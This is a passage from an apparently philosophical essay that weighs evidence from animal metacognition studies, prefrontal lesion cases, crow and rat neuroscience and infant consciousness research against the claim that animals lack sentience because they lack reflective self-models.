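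| Strong | Rhesus macaques | Success on many metacognition tests, with supporting evidence from the brain | They may respond to uncertainty without representing it |
| Moderate | Other macaques, baboons and capuchins | Some success, with fewer tests or mixed results | Capuchins often search when they don't need to |
| Suggestive | Dolphins, magpies, cleaner wrasse, rats and pigeons | Success on one kind of test, or conflicting results | Small samples, failed replications or simpler explanations |
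| Weak | Pigs and chickens | A few experiments | The results are ambiguous or did not replicate |
| Very little | Cattle, sheep and most farmed fish | Almost no relevant experiments | Nobody knows how they would do |

At least one metacognition experiment besides the rooster study has used chickens. In 2011 Noriyuki Nakamura and colleagues had pigeons and a few bantams, a small type of chicken, search for a disk of a different color and then choose between a risky and a safe option. The birds tended to choose the safe option after mistakes. As with the monkeys' bets, they might have been relying on how they had just behaved.

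Humans kill far more chickens and fish for food than any other vertebrates, but researchers have spent decades refining these tests on macaques, which people rarely farm. Anyone who denies that macaques can represent their own mental states therefore has to explain away a large body of evidence. There is much less such evidence for chickens, cattle or salmon, mainly because few researchers have looked for it.

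## Whether experience needs self-reflection at all

Researchers know very little about whether chickens or salmon can represent their own mental states, but this matters only if experience requires self-representation. If a creature can feel pain without representing itself as being in pain, a chicken could fail every test of self-representation and still suffer.

Refuting the premise outright would require finding a creature that has experiences but doesn't represent its own mental states, and animals such as chickens can't tell us whether they fit that description. Scientists can, however, study people with damage to the brain areas that supposedly produce these representations. They can also test whether animals behave in ways that, in humans, depend on conscious perception.

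### What prefrontal damage should do

According to Lau, LeDoux and Brown, the factory worker needs certain prefrontal areas to feel her burn. If an accident destroyed those areas, she might still pull her hand away, and even guess correctly which finger she had burned, but she should feel nothing, much as people with blindsight see nothing on their blind side. Partial damage should weaken or distort her experience.

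The prediction depends on where the higher-order states are. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025), a review of recordings from inside the human brain, notes that higher-order theorists generally expect to find them in the prefrontal cortex, though Gennaro expects them elsewhere. On a first-order theory, by contrast, the worker might lose her ability to plan or judge her own performance, but the burn would hurt as before.

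*Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025) points out that global workspace theorists also give the prefrontal cortex an important role. If experience survives without the prefrontal cortex, that counts against both theories, at least in their usual forms. If it doesn't, the reason may be that the brain can no longer broadcast information, rather than that it can no longer self-reflect. So evidence about the prefrontal cortex can weaken the theory premise but can't establish it.

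### Patients who lost most of their frontal lobes

The best-known case against the view that experience needs the prefrontal cortex comes from Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017). *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front* describes Patient A, whose surgeons had removed most of both frontal lobes. He later toured a neurological institute with a small party that included two distinguished neurologists, and no one noticed anything unusual about him for more than an hour, until someone pointed him out. Another patient's IQ rose after surgeons removed nearly all of the prefrontal cortex on both sides to treat epilepsy. A young man who had fallen on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes married, raised two children and never complained of any change in what he perceived.

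Damage to the back of the cortex removes particular kinds of experience, such as color, more often than damage to the front does. When surgeons electrically stimulate the back, patients may see flashes or feel touches, but stimulating most of the front rarely changes what they experience. Boly and colleagues conclude that a "posterior hot zone" probably specifies what people experience, and that the prefrontal cortex is not necessary for consciousness.

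Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied in a companion paper on whether a few null findings should falsify prefrontal theories. They concluded that the prefrontal cortex has an "essential role" in subjective perception, a phrase quoted in *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia*. Michel, in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, develops their point that the brain has spare capacity, so a patient's remaining tissue may take over from what is missing, especially when researchers test the patient long afterward. Michel adds that most people who lost the entire prefrontal cortex would probably die or be too impaired to test. The patients in published cases therefore likely had less extensive damage.

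These patients may also have deficits they don't know about. Many people who lose half their visual field after a stroke don't notice the loss. Estimates of the share who don't notice range from 19% to 88%, depending partly on how soon after the stroke doctors ask. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people monitor themselves, could both weaken experience and stop the patient from noticing.

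Michel argues that a patient's report could never refute a higher-order theory. On such a theory, a person's experience of red is conscious because she is aware of having it, and she needs that same awareness to say that she sees red. So if a patient with prefrontal damage says she sees red, her statement is evidence that the mechanism producing this awareness still works.

This protects higher-order theories in general, but not any particular claim about where the mechanism is. If Patient A could report what he saw, then the mechanism for such reports was either outside the tissue his surgeons removed or had moved to what remained. Either answer weakens the case for denying animal sentience. One reason to think that pigs and chickens lack the machinery for experience was that humans have so much more prefrontal cortex, and that reason loses force if a man with very little of it can still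 report what he sees.

Michel also describes experiments in which interfering with the prefrontal cortex seems to change consciousness. Monkeys with damage on one side responded to only one of two threatening objects, ignoring the one on the side opposite the damage. In anesthetized rats, chemically stimulating the prefrontal cortex reversed the anesthesia, but stimulating two sites in the parietal cortex did not. *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia*, also a study of rats, instead links that capacity to activity in the posteromedial cortex, toward the back of the brain. But the rat results are of little use to someone who thinks rats feel nothing, because they are evidence about consciousness only if rats are conscious when awake.

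### Seeing well but judging badly

*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people can lose some of their insight into what they see without seeing any worse. It compared seven patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex, 11 with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 healthy people. On each of 200 trials, a participant saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, said which held more dots, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 65% right.

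The researchers then calculated how well each person's confidence separated their correct answers from their mistakes, a measure called *meta-d′*. It has the same units as *d′*, a standard measure of how well someone can tell the two circles apart. The ratio *meta-d′/d′* is 1 if a person's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers, and lower if it doesn't.

The ratio averaged 0.88 in healthy people and 0.84 in patients with temporal lobe damage, but only 0.46 in those with prefrontal damage. The prefrontal patients judged the dots as accurately as everyone else and were just as confident overall, but they were worse at knowing which of their answers were right. In a similar test with lists of words, their insight into their own memories was normal.

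If experience depended on the ability to monitor one's own perception, these patients' visual experience should presumably have become much poorer. Nothing in the results suggests that it did, but the study can't settle this because it wasn't designed to measure how visible the dots were. The patients' accurate answers don't prove that the dots looked normal, since people with blindsight can also answer accurately.

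A higher-order theorist can also say that a confidence rating is not the kind of higher-order state that makes perception conscious. Rosenthal's theory, for example, requires only an unconscious thought that one is seeing dots, not a good estimate of whether one has counted them correctly. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the animal premise, because if a person can do badly at metacognition and still have the higher-order states that experience requires, a rat or pigeon that does badly may have them too.

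Other studies fit higher-order theories better. A second image shown soon after a first can keep people from seeing the first. Michel reports that patients with prefrontal damage needed a longer gap between the two images to see the first, and that the damage affected how visible they said it was more than how accurately they identified it, as a higher-order theorist would expect. But the effect was small and the patients still saw the images, so Boly and colleagues infer that the frontal areas adjust experience without producing it. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex made healthy people less likely to call a target visible, without making them less accurate. A later team found no such effect after excluding about 30% of its subjects, but other researchers have criticized the exclusions.

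### Looking for experience without a report

In many experiments, the prefrontal cortex becomes more active when people see an image than when they miss it. But participants usually have to say whether they saw it, so the activity might reflect deciding and answering. To separate seeing from responding, researchers show people things that they plainly see but don't have to respond to.

*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes one such experiment. When people saw images they could ignore, their visual areas responded strongly but their prefrontal cortex responded only weakly. The prefrontal cortex responded strongly once the images mattered for the task. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* found no code for conscious perception in the prefrontal cortex during a task in which people did not have to report what they perceived.

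Michel has evidence that the prefrontal cortex does more than prepare an answer. When people look at an ambiguous figure, such as a drawing of a cube that seems to flip back and forth, magnetic stimulation of the inferior frontal cortex changes how often it flips. Activity there therefore helps determine what people see, though Michel grants that it might select an experience without being part of it. *Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision* suggests that the prefrontal cortex may be needed only when an image is complex or ambiguous. If something similar holds for pain, feeling a burn probably wouldn't require the prefrontal cortex, because a burn is not very ambiguous.

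Nearly all these studies concern vision, whereas the denial concerns suffering. Boly and colleagues acknowledge that some prefrontal regions may contribute feelings of reflection, value and emotion. Michel sets pain aside, because even people who think the back of the brain is enough for vision needn't say the same about pain.

### Why the 2025 Cogitate results bear only indirectly

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neutral researchers and supporters of rival theories, ran the largest recent test of theories of consciousness. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), they recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Before collecting the data, they wrote down what each of the two theories predicted.

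Neither theory did well. Integrated information theorists had predicted sustained synchronization within the back of the cortex, which the researchers did not find. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, which was mostly missing. A computer using recordings from inside the brain could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy from posterior areas and about 70% from prefrontal ones. But it mostly could not tell from prefrontal activity which way a face was turned, although people plainly see that.

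Ferrante and colleagues did not test higher-order theories, but they say that the challenges extend to theories that share the predictions they tested. Whether a higher-order theory shares them depends on the version. If the prefrontal cortex has to contain a full copy of what a person sees, as some theorists think, then it should contain the direction of the face. If it only has to mark a visual state as reliable, it may not contain that detail, just as a light switch, in Michel's comparison, doesn't show what is in the room.

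The experiment also used images that people could see easily, so it did not compare seen images with unseen ones. The researchers tested supporters' predictions about where in the brain each theory's mechanism of consciousness is, not whether that mechanism produces consciousness. Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, argues that a successful prediction supports a theory only as deeply as a failed prediction would have damaged the theory. By that standard, even results that clearly favored the prefrontal cortex would have provided little evidence about whether experience requires self-reflection.

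### The first direct trials

A more relevant project tests first-order and higher-order theories against each other. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) describes the design. Victor Lamme represents the first-order side, and Lau and Brown represent two higher-order theories. All three agreed to experiments that could count against their own views.

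One experiment uses the edges of the visual field, where the eye picks up little color or detail, but people tend to feel that they see the whole scene in color. If their experience there is richer than the activity in their visual areas would predict, something else in the brain may be adding to it. The other experiment uses change blindness, in which people fail to notice large changes in a picture. They may never have consciously seen the details that changed, or they may have seen them and failed to compare them. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* explains that first-order theorists favor the second account because they think people experience more than they can report. The researchers want to control for what happens after perception and find out whether activity in the prefrontal cortex still tracks what people see.

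In February 2025, the project's director, Biyu Jade He, said that early behavioral results from the first experiment gave higher-order theories weak, inconclusive support. She expected the best evidence to come from brain scans, which were still under way. The behavioral effect also has another possible explanation. According to an abstract in Vision Sciences Society's *Decision Making* (2025), the idea that experience is inflated at the edges of vision came from findings that people are too quick to report detecting something there and too confident in those reports. People could make both mistakes without their experience being richer.

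*How ETHOS* (Templeton World Charity Foundation, 2025) describes another project, which compares higher-order theories with one another. In one planned experiment, researchers will use hypnosis to suggest to people that a red apple is green, and test whether the higher-order representation changes. The results could matter as much for animals as a victory of higher-order theories over first-order ones would. On the less demanding higher-order theories, the higher-order state may only indicate that a perception is strong and reliable. Macaques that decline hard tests seem to have something like this state, so a result favoring those theories would not help anyone who wants to deny animal sentience.

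### Monkeys that see without noticing

It is hard to tell conscious from unconscious perception in animals because they can't describe what they perceive. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys with blindsight touched the right place on a screen when they had to pick a location, but chose "nothing appeared" when that option was available. Michel cites a similar finding from a 2021 study by Kato and colleagues, in which monkeys with blindsight had to search for a target. They looked straight at it even when it was on the blind side, but then kept searching, as if they didn't know they had found it.

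As with Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys, a skeptic can explain the behavior by the strength of unconscious signals. But then it is an odd coincidence that damage to the same part of the brain makes both monkeys and humans respond to stimuli without noticing them. Humans report losing conscious sight. The skeptic has to say that monkeys lose something that plays the same role in their behavior but was never conscious.

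In 2021 Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues found a way to test monkeys with healthy brains, using a task in which people respond in opposite ways depending on whether they are aware of a cue. The cue appeared on one side of a screen, and the target then usually appeared on the other. When people could see the cue, they learned to expect the target on the opposite side and responded faster when it appeared there. When the cue was too brief to notice, it drew their attention to its own side, and they responded more slowly to a target on the opposite side. Rhesus monkeys showed the same reversal.

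This is better evidence than a difference in accuracy, because an unconscious process that got stronger would probably push the monkeys further in the same direction. The skeptic can answer that monkeys have two unconscious processes, a fast one that pulls attention toward any flash and a slower one that learns rules but needs to see the cue for longer. The experiment doesn't rule this out. But the same explanation would fit the human results if people couldn't talk, and it would be false, since people do see the longer cues. The skeptic therefore needs an independent reason to treat monkeys differently.

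A higher-order theorist may accept both studies. Some of the best evidence for metacognition in animals comes from macaques, so if they see consciously, that may be because they represent their own mental states. Animals for which there is no such evidence pose a greater threat to the theory premise.

### Crow neurons that follow the crow's answer

Birds are a harder case for anyone who ties experience to human brain anatomy, because they don't have a layered cortex like mammals do. In 2020 Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a faint mark on a screen. After a short delay, a colored signal indicated whether the crow should, for instance, move its head if it had seen the mark and keep still if it hadn't, or do the reverse, so it could not prepare a particular movement while it waited.

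Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from single neurons in a part of the crow's brain that handles complex tasks, somewhat as the prefrontal cortex does in primates. Shortly after the mark appeared, the activity of many neurons depended on how bright it was. Later, the activity of many neurons depended on what the crow was about to report. When the mark was so faint that the crow sometimes missed it, these neurons responded differently to detected and missed marks, although the image was the same. They also tended to be active when the crow reported a mark that wasn't there.

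A skeptic would say that the neurons tracked a decision, not an experience. The crow couldn't plan its movement, but it could have settled on "yes" or "no" and stored the answer, as could a machine that detects faint marks. I think this objection is right as far as it goes, but first-order theorists also raise it against much of the evidence that human experience depends on the prefrontal cortex. If activity that tracks a report shows only a decision, a skeptic about crows has to give up some of the best of that human evidence too. There is a good case that crows have experiences if such activity does show an experience.

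### What makes pain unpleasant

Pain matters more than sight does for the denial of animal sentience. *Minding Mammals* (Shriver, 2006) starts from the two pain pathways that also interested Carruthers. One of them makes pain unpleasant, and the anterior cingulate cortex is an important part of it. When surgeons destroy this area to treat severe pain, patients say that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it.

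Conversely, a patient with damage to the other pathway, which locates pain, described a clearly unpleasant feeling "somewhere between fingertips and shoulder" but couldn't say what it was like or exactly where it was. In another study, people put their hands in painfully hot water while hypnotists suggested that it was either more or less unpleasant. Activity in the anterior cingulate rose and fell with how unpleasant the participants said the water was.

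All mammals have an anterior cingulate, and in rats it seems to do the same job. Perry Fuchs and colleagues made one paw of each rat unusually sensitive, then put the rats in a chamber with a dark side and a light side. Rats normally prefer the dark, but these rats got shocks to the sensitive paw there and equally strong shocks to the other paw in the light, so they began to spend much more time in the light. After the researchers destroyed the anterior cingulate, the rats stopped avoiding the shocks to the sensitive paw and went back to the dark, though they still jerked the paw away from each shock.

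Another team chemically stimulated the area in uninjured rats, and the rats learned to avoid the place where it happened. When the team blocked activity in the area, rats did not learn to avoid a place where something hurt them. Activity in the area therefore seems to make rats learn to avoid whatever harms them.

A skeptic can accept all of this and say that rats are like Carruthers's imaginary patient Mary because they have an unfelt drive to escape pain, which their anterior cingulate produces. On that view, the experiments show where the drive comes from but leave open whether the rats feel anything.

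A skeptic who gives this reply must say what else humans have that turns the drive into felt unpleasantness. Reflection alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the surgical patients can still think and talk about their pain even though it is no longer bad for them. The badness of pain therefore seems to depend on the part of the system that humans share with rats. The skeptic can still hold that reflection is also necessary. But Shriver objects that it is unclear what research could confirm or refute Carruthers's theory, on which a pain is conscious if it is available to higher-order thought. The experiments on metacognition partly address this objection, but they don't show that pain requires metacognition.

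### Lame chickens and medicated feed

Shriver's argument doesn't extend directly to chickens or fish, which have no anterior cingulate cortex. He thinks it would be premature to conclude that they lack anything with the same function, since they clearly avoid harmful things. For chickens, how they behave when they can get relief is more relevant evidence.

Many broilers, fast-growing chickens raised for meat, become lame. In 2000 T. C. Danbury and colleagues taught lame and healthy broilers to tell apart two feeds of different colors, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen, and then let them choose. Lame birds ate more of the medicated feed than healthy birds did, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of medicated feed in its diet. The drug also helped lame birds walk better.

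The simplest explanation is that the birds were in pain and ate what made them feel better. But carprofen also reduces inflammation, and a bird that feels nothing might still learn to prefer a feed that makes walking easier. Learning by itself is weak evidence that an animal feels anything. Shriver mentions that even headless cockroaches can learn to hold their legs clear of an electrified liquid, and that spinal cords cut off from the brain can learn to avoid harmful stimuli.

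Still, the chickens' behavior was more complicated than anything a spinal cord does alone. They learned to associate a feed's color with relief that came some time after eating, and the worse their legs were, the more of that feed they chose. To explain this without felt pain, a skeptic has to posit an unfelt state that arises from injury, gets worse as the injury does, responds to a painkiller and changes what the bird chooses. That state would do nearly everything that pain does in a human with a bad hip. Nothing rules it out, but showing that it exists in chickens would take evidence from outside this experiment.

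### How far the unconscious explanation can go

A skeptic can make similar replies to any experiment on animals. In Birch's *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (2025), a character called Skepticus makes them in a debate with a believer and a moderate. Skepticus points out that a patient who reported seeing nothing walked down a long corridor and avoided every obstacle. If unconscious vision is enough for that, he argues, complicated behavior in an animal is no evidence of experience.

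The moderate, whose views are closest to Birch's, answers that such cases of unfelt emotion are rare. Nobody has shown that unfelt emotions usually drive human behavior, so explaining a dog's excitement as unfelt means inventing a kind of state for animals that we don't accept in ourselves.

This objection is less decisive against higher-order theorists than it may seem, because they think the dog has the same first-order state as an excited human and lacks only awareness of that state. But they then have to say what the awareness does. If it changes how creatures learn or choose, animals that learn and choose in the same way probably have it. If it does almost nothing except let people talk about their experiences, no behavior in an animal that can't talk could show that it is there.

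Birch's skeptic is willing to accept the second answer. He notes that experience has very little function in some higher-order theories, and concludes that scientists should not use it to explain what animals do. But if behavior can't show that a chicken feels pain, it also can't show that the chicken feels nothing, so the case for denying animal sentience would rest entirely on the philosophical arguments for higher-order theories. Those arguments don't favor the demanding versions.

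### What researchers believe

Most researchers who have taken a public position think that at least some other animals are conscious. In July 2012, a group of neuroscientists at a conference in Cambridge signed the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness. It states that all mammals and birds, and many other creatures such as octopuses, have the neurological equipment that generates consciousness, and that an animal can have emotional states without a neocortex. The 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness states that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. Birch, who helped organize the New York declaration, reports 536 signatories.

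Both documents record opinions, and people who disagreed had no reason to sign. Surveys are a somewhat better guide, because skeptics can answer them too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 89% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that some cats are conscious. The figure was about 65% for fish and about 35% for flies. Marcela Benítez and colleagues more recently surveyed 100 researchers who study animal behavior about emotions in animals. About 78% thought most or all birds have emotions, and 53% thought so of fish. Neither survey included a choice between first-order and higher-order theories, so the answers may partly reflect the everyday impressions that Soares distrusts.

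The dissenters are few but well qualified. Among living skeptics, Birch lists the neuroscientists Rolls, LeDoux and Lau, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, and Carruthers. In *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024), he writes that he has met very few people who can keep doubting that mammals are sentient, and points especially to those who link consciousness to the granular prefrontal cortex, a type of frontal cortex most developed in primates. That group's doubt about animals depends on the strength of the evidence for this link.

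A skeptic also need not believe that animals feel nothing. Heyes mainly questions whether the experiments support the conclusions others draw from them. Carruthers now thinks there is no fact to discover about whether most animals have experiences. Expert support for the denial would have to come from researchers who are confident that pigs and chickens have no experience, and Birch's list contains fewer of those than its length suggests.

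## Newborns and absorbed adults under the same criterion

If experience requires a reflective self-model, the requirement applies to humans too, and some humans may not meet it. A newborn baby cries when a nurse pricks its heel, but it can't say that it is in pain, and it probably has no thoughts about its own mind. Philosophers have often used such similarities between babies and animals in what they call the argument from marginal cases. Against the denial, it goes like this:

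1. A being feels pain only if it has a reflective self-model.
2. Pigs don't have one, so a burn doesn't hurt a pig, and nobody wrongs the pig by burning it.
3. Newborn babies don't have one either.
4. So a burn doesn't hurt a newborn, and nobody wrongs the newborn by burning it.

Most people reject the conclusion. They can deny step 1, but then pigs may feel pain. If they deny step 3, they have to say what a newborn has that an adult pig lacks. They can also insist that burning a newborn wrongs it even though it feels nothing, but this contradicts the moral premise.

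Yudkowsky accepts that newborns feel nothing. According to Rival Voices, he said in 2015 that he would be more shocked to discover that a newborn was sentient than that a cow was, and he was still arguing that newborns aren't conscious at a conference in 2023. He has also compared finding a sentient newborn to finding fairies in the garden. He would still be very averse to anyone causing a newborn pain, because he worries that it might make later, conscious moments of that person's life worse.

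This answer is consistent because Yudkowsky applies his criterion to humans too and accepts a result that few people like, much as SaidAchmiz did with very young children. His reason for not hurting the baby is also about experience, though the experience comes later.

### Surgery without anaesthetic

Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic. Birch describes the case of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who died in 1985, five weeks after hours of heart surgery. The anaesthesiologist had given him a drug that paralyzed him, but nothing for pain. She later told his mother, Jill, that he had been too sick for powerful anaesthetics, and that nobody had ever shown her that premature babies feel pain. Jill Lawson learned that this was common practice and campaigned to change it.

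Around the same time, K. J. S. Anand, then a doctoral student at Oxford, led a randomized trial comparing light and deep anaesthesia in newborns. Under light anaesthesia, the babies' stress response to surgery was three to five times greater than that of adults, and this response was itself dangerous. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Society of Anesthesiology recommended anaesthesia and pain relief for newborns.

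Anand had measured stress rather than experience, and he and a colleague wrote that none of the data they reviewed showed whether newborns experienced anything. A skeptic could have said that the babies were only reacting to injury, as skeptics say about animals. Doctors didn't have to settle that question, because the stress put the babies at risk whether or not they felt it. Researchers have since linked signs of pain and stress in newborns to long-term developmental problems.

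This evidence supports Yudkowsky's answer. Even someone who is sure that newborns feel nothing has a good reason to want them anaesthetized if surgery without anaesthetic harms the people they will become. But this reason concerns only the later harm. By that reasoning, a burn that healed completely and had no effect on later life would not harm the baby, and a drug that stopped the pain without preventing any of the later problems would not benefit the baby.

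### When there is no later person

Jeffrey Lawson's surgeons were trying to save him, so they had a future person to think about. Suppose instead that doctors are deciding whether to give morphine to a newborn who they know will die within days whatever they do. On Yudkowsky's view, she feels nothing now, and she will have no later experiences for the pain to affect. The doctors might give her the morphine to comfort her parents, or in case Yudkowsky is wrong about newborns, but if he is right, it does nothing for her.

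Severe dementia raises the same problem at the other end of life. Suppose a man has lost his self-model and will never get it back. Effects on a later person can't explain why a nurse should be gentle when she cleans his bedsores. His earlier wish for good care in old age is a reason to be gentle, but he won't feel anything if the nurse ignores it, so it isn't a reason about his experience. Another possible reason is that healthy people would dread growing old if nurses treated such patients roughly. This reason concerns experience, but it protects the patient only for the sake of other people, and only if they find out.

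In practice, it would be hard to know that a patient had lost his self-model. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who developed an inflammation of the brain at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Staff presumed she was unconscious and didn't explain her feeding tube to her. She later reported that she had been frightened and had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain when they suctioned her airway. Her illness was not dementia, but her case shows that people can lose almost every outward sign of reflection and still suffer. That is a reason for caution about actual patients, though it doesn't help a patient who really has no self-model left.

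### Potential, species and family

People who want to protect these humans but not pigs sometimes appeal to potential, since a newborn will normally develop a self-model and a pig never will. An impartial judge could check this difference, so it is not just a preference for humans. But if potential gives a baby a claim now, a being that feels nothing can have a moral claim of its own, and the moral premise is false.

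A newborn's potential also doesn't explain what is bad about a burn that she can't feel and that leaves no trace. It may explain why killing her is bad, since death would take away everything she was going to experience.

A criterion based on potential also excludes the dying newborn and the man with dementia, and it includes beings that many people would leave out. Birch notes that the philosopher Michael Tooley denied that fetuses or newborns are persons with a right to life, and that some of his critics think being a potential person is enough for that right. Anyone who appeals to potential to include newborns has to consider what it implies for embryos.

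A criterion of species membership covers all humans, including the dying newborn, because it gives everyone the treatment that is right for normal adults of their kind. But it would exclude a pig that, through a freak mutation, had a complete human self-model and suffered as humans do, even though the pig would have exactly what matters under the denial. To include this pig, a defender could say that a being counts if it has a self-model *or* belongs to a species whose members normally have one. This rule gives the verdicts most people want, but its second half needs a justification other than the importance of experience, since it is needed to cover the dying newborn because she has no experience.

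Family ties could provide a reason not to hurt a baby in two ways. First, parents suffer when someone hurts their baby. This reason is about experience, so it fits the moral premise, but it makes the baby like the expensive dog whose owner keeps it away from the hot pipe. It also doesn't apply to an orphan, and it applies equally to any pig that a family loves. Second, parents may have a special duty to their own child that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. That duty wouldn't explain why strangers shouldn't hurt the child, and if the child feels nothing, the duty isn't a reason about experience either.

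Someone who accepts any of these reasons can still think that pigs don't matter, but they can no longer say that they exclude pigs simply by applying one test of experience to everybody. If a being that fails the test can matter because it is human or has a human family, they have to explain why nothing similar could make a pig matter.

### Looking for a self-model in infants

The other way to protect newborns is to argue that they do represent their own mental states. Passos-Ferreira (2023) reports in *Are Infants Conscious?* that Carruthers accepted in 2000 that infants are not conscious on his theory, and explained away the intuition that they are, as he did for dogs. Gennaro disagrees, arguing that infants have innate concepts of things like the self and the body and acquire concepts of mental states during their first year. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who thinks that a conscious state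 represents itself, suggests that infants' states may represent themselves without any concepts.

Passos-Ferreira finds no evidence that newborns have thoughts about their own mental states, and points out that Gennaro's defense may not apply at birth. Kriegel's defense might, but if the simple self-representation it relies on is enough, pigs may have it too.

The best evidence for metacognition in infants comes from older babies. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (Goupil and Kouider, 2016) tested 29 infants aged 18 months. Each infant watched someone hide a toy in one of two boxes, waited 3 to 12 seconds, then pointed to a box and was allowed to search it. The researchers had secretly put the toy out of reach so they could measure how long the infants kept searching. The infants searched longer when they had pointed to the right box.

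In a second experiment, 22 infants sometimes received a box that they couldn't open. They could ask a parent for help or reach for the other box, and they were more likely to ask for help if their first choice had been right. In a third, a face appeared briefly on one side of a screen, and 55 infants aged 12 months chose which side to look at. When the face had been up long enough to see, they kept looking at the side they had chosen for longer if it was correct. When they chose wrongly, their brains produced a stronger electrical signal of a kind that also follows mistakes in adults, though it came about 300 milliseconds later than in adults.

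Crystal's objection to the monkey experiments applies here too, since infants might search longer just because their memory is strong. Goupil and Kouider reply that infants should then have searched less after longer delays, and they found no significant effect of delay. But with so few infants, they could easily have missed one.

The idea of measuring persistence came from research on rats, which wait longer for a reward when they have made the right choice. If someone tries to protect infants by arguing that persistence shows a one-year-old monitors its own mind, it is hard to see why persistence wouldn't show the same about a rat. Nobody has run these tests on newborns, who can't point and whose frontal connections are even less mature than a one-year-old's.

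### Signs of experience in infants

Other researchers have looked for experience itself. In *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants* (2013), Kouider and colleagues showed faces to 80 infants aged 5, 12 or 15 months, and hid the faces to varying degrees by showing other images before and after them. When adults report seeing such a face, a characteristic brain wave begins about 300 milliseconds after the face appears. Infants of all three ages showed a similar wave when the faces were visible enough. At five months the wave was weak and began after about 900 milliseconds, compared with about 750 in the older infants.

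The wave may not be a sign of experience. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* notes that other researchers have linked it to recognition memory. Lawrence Ward, a neuroscientist outside the team, told the journalist Gabrielsen that he expected several patterns of brain activity to turn out to correlate with consciousness.

There is also some evidence about newborns. In *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?* (2024), Passos-Ferreira describes an experiment in which babies repeatedly hear four identical tones followed by a different one, and then hear five identical tones. The last tone now matches the four before it, so a listener can notice the change only by remembering the pattern of the earlier sequences. Awake, attentive adults show a late brain response to this change, but adults who are asleep, in a coma or not paying attention don't. Awake newborns in their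 first week show a similar response.

Newborns also have early versions of the brain networks that adults use for attention and for thinking about themselves. But infants under about seven months can see some images that a second image would hide from an adult. This may mean they lack the feedback within visual areas that Lamme's theory requires. Passos-Ferreira concludes that the case for newborn consciousness is strong but not settled, and reports that even some theorists who tie consciousness to higher cognition now see evidence of consciousness in newborns.

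For pain, she cites a brain-scanning study in which researchers poked newborns and adults with a blunt rod. Eighteen of the 20 brain regions active in the adults were also active in the babies, including the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps make pain unpleasant. The babies' brains responded to a light poke the way the adults' brains responded to a poke four times as strong. But many of these regions also respond to sudden sounds or flashes, so the scans don't prove that the babies were in pain.

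Experts still disagree about when infants become conscious. *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023), a review by Bayne and colleagues, contrasts researchers who think consciousness is present at or near birth with others who think it takes at least a year. Lorina Naci, who co-wrote the review, is in the first group. In *New research sheds fresh light on the mystery of infant consciousness*, she says that newborns can combine what they sense into coherent conscious experiences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the evidence has convinced many experts that newborns feel pain. It also says that some theories suggest young infants may not be conscious, including higher-order theories that tie consciousness to the prefrontal cortex.

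One prominent skeptic, the fetal pain expert Stuart Derbyshire, has changed his mind. In the 1990s he argued that conscious experience begins only about four months after birth and depends on social interaction, a view Birch compares to Rolls's theory. In 2020 Derbyshire and John Bockmann wrote that a fetus may have an "immediate and unreflective pain experience" from as early as 12 weeks of pregnancy. Derbyshire changed his view because he came to think that pain might not require reflection, not because he decided that fetuses can reflect on their pain.

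Yudkowsky could still keep his view. Researchers identified these signs in adults, who have self-models, so he can say that the signs indicate experience only in people with self-models. But he would then be dismissing the evidence from newborns because of his theory, so that evidence can't count as support for it. People who are more confident that newborns feel pain than that experience requires a self-model have good reason to reject the theory, and with it his case against pig sentience.

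### Adults who are not thinking about themselves

Healthy adults also spend much of their time not reflecting on their own minds. Yudkowsky has said he isn't sure that people are conscious in states like "flow", when they are so absorbed in an activity that they stop thinking about themselves. Tomasik quotes him as suggesting that people may be conscious only while they wonder whether they are, and that their experiences at other times may be "of no ethical value".

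Suppose the factory worker is absorbed in a repair when her hand touches the hot pipe. Pain tends to interrupt whatever a person is doing, so she would soon be thinking about the burn, and Yudkowsky's view doesn't imply that it is harmless. But if she is conscious only while she wonders whether she is, she may be least likely to feel the worst pain, because someone whose sleeve is on fire won't pause to ask herself whether she is conscious, as someone with a mild burn might.

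Many people also recall vivid experiences from times when they had little sense of themselves. One online commenter described waking up and realizing that he had been lying there for several minutes thinking about random things without being aware of himself. He said there was experience but no awareness of it. The people mentioned earlier whose self-directed thinking had stopped made similar reports, and one added that his body and the world around him no longer felt separate.

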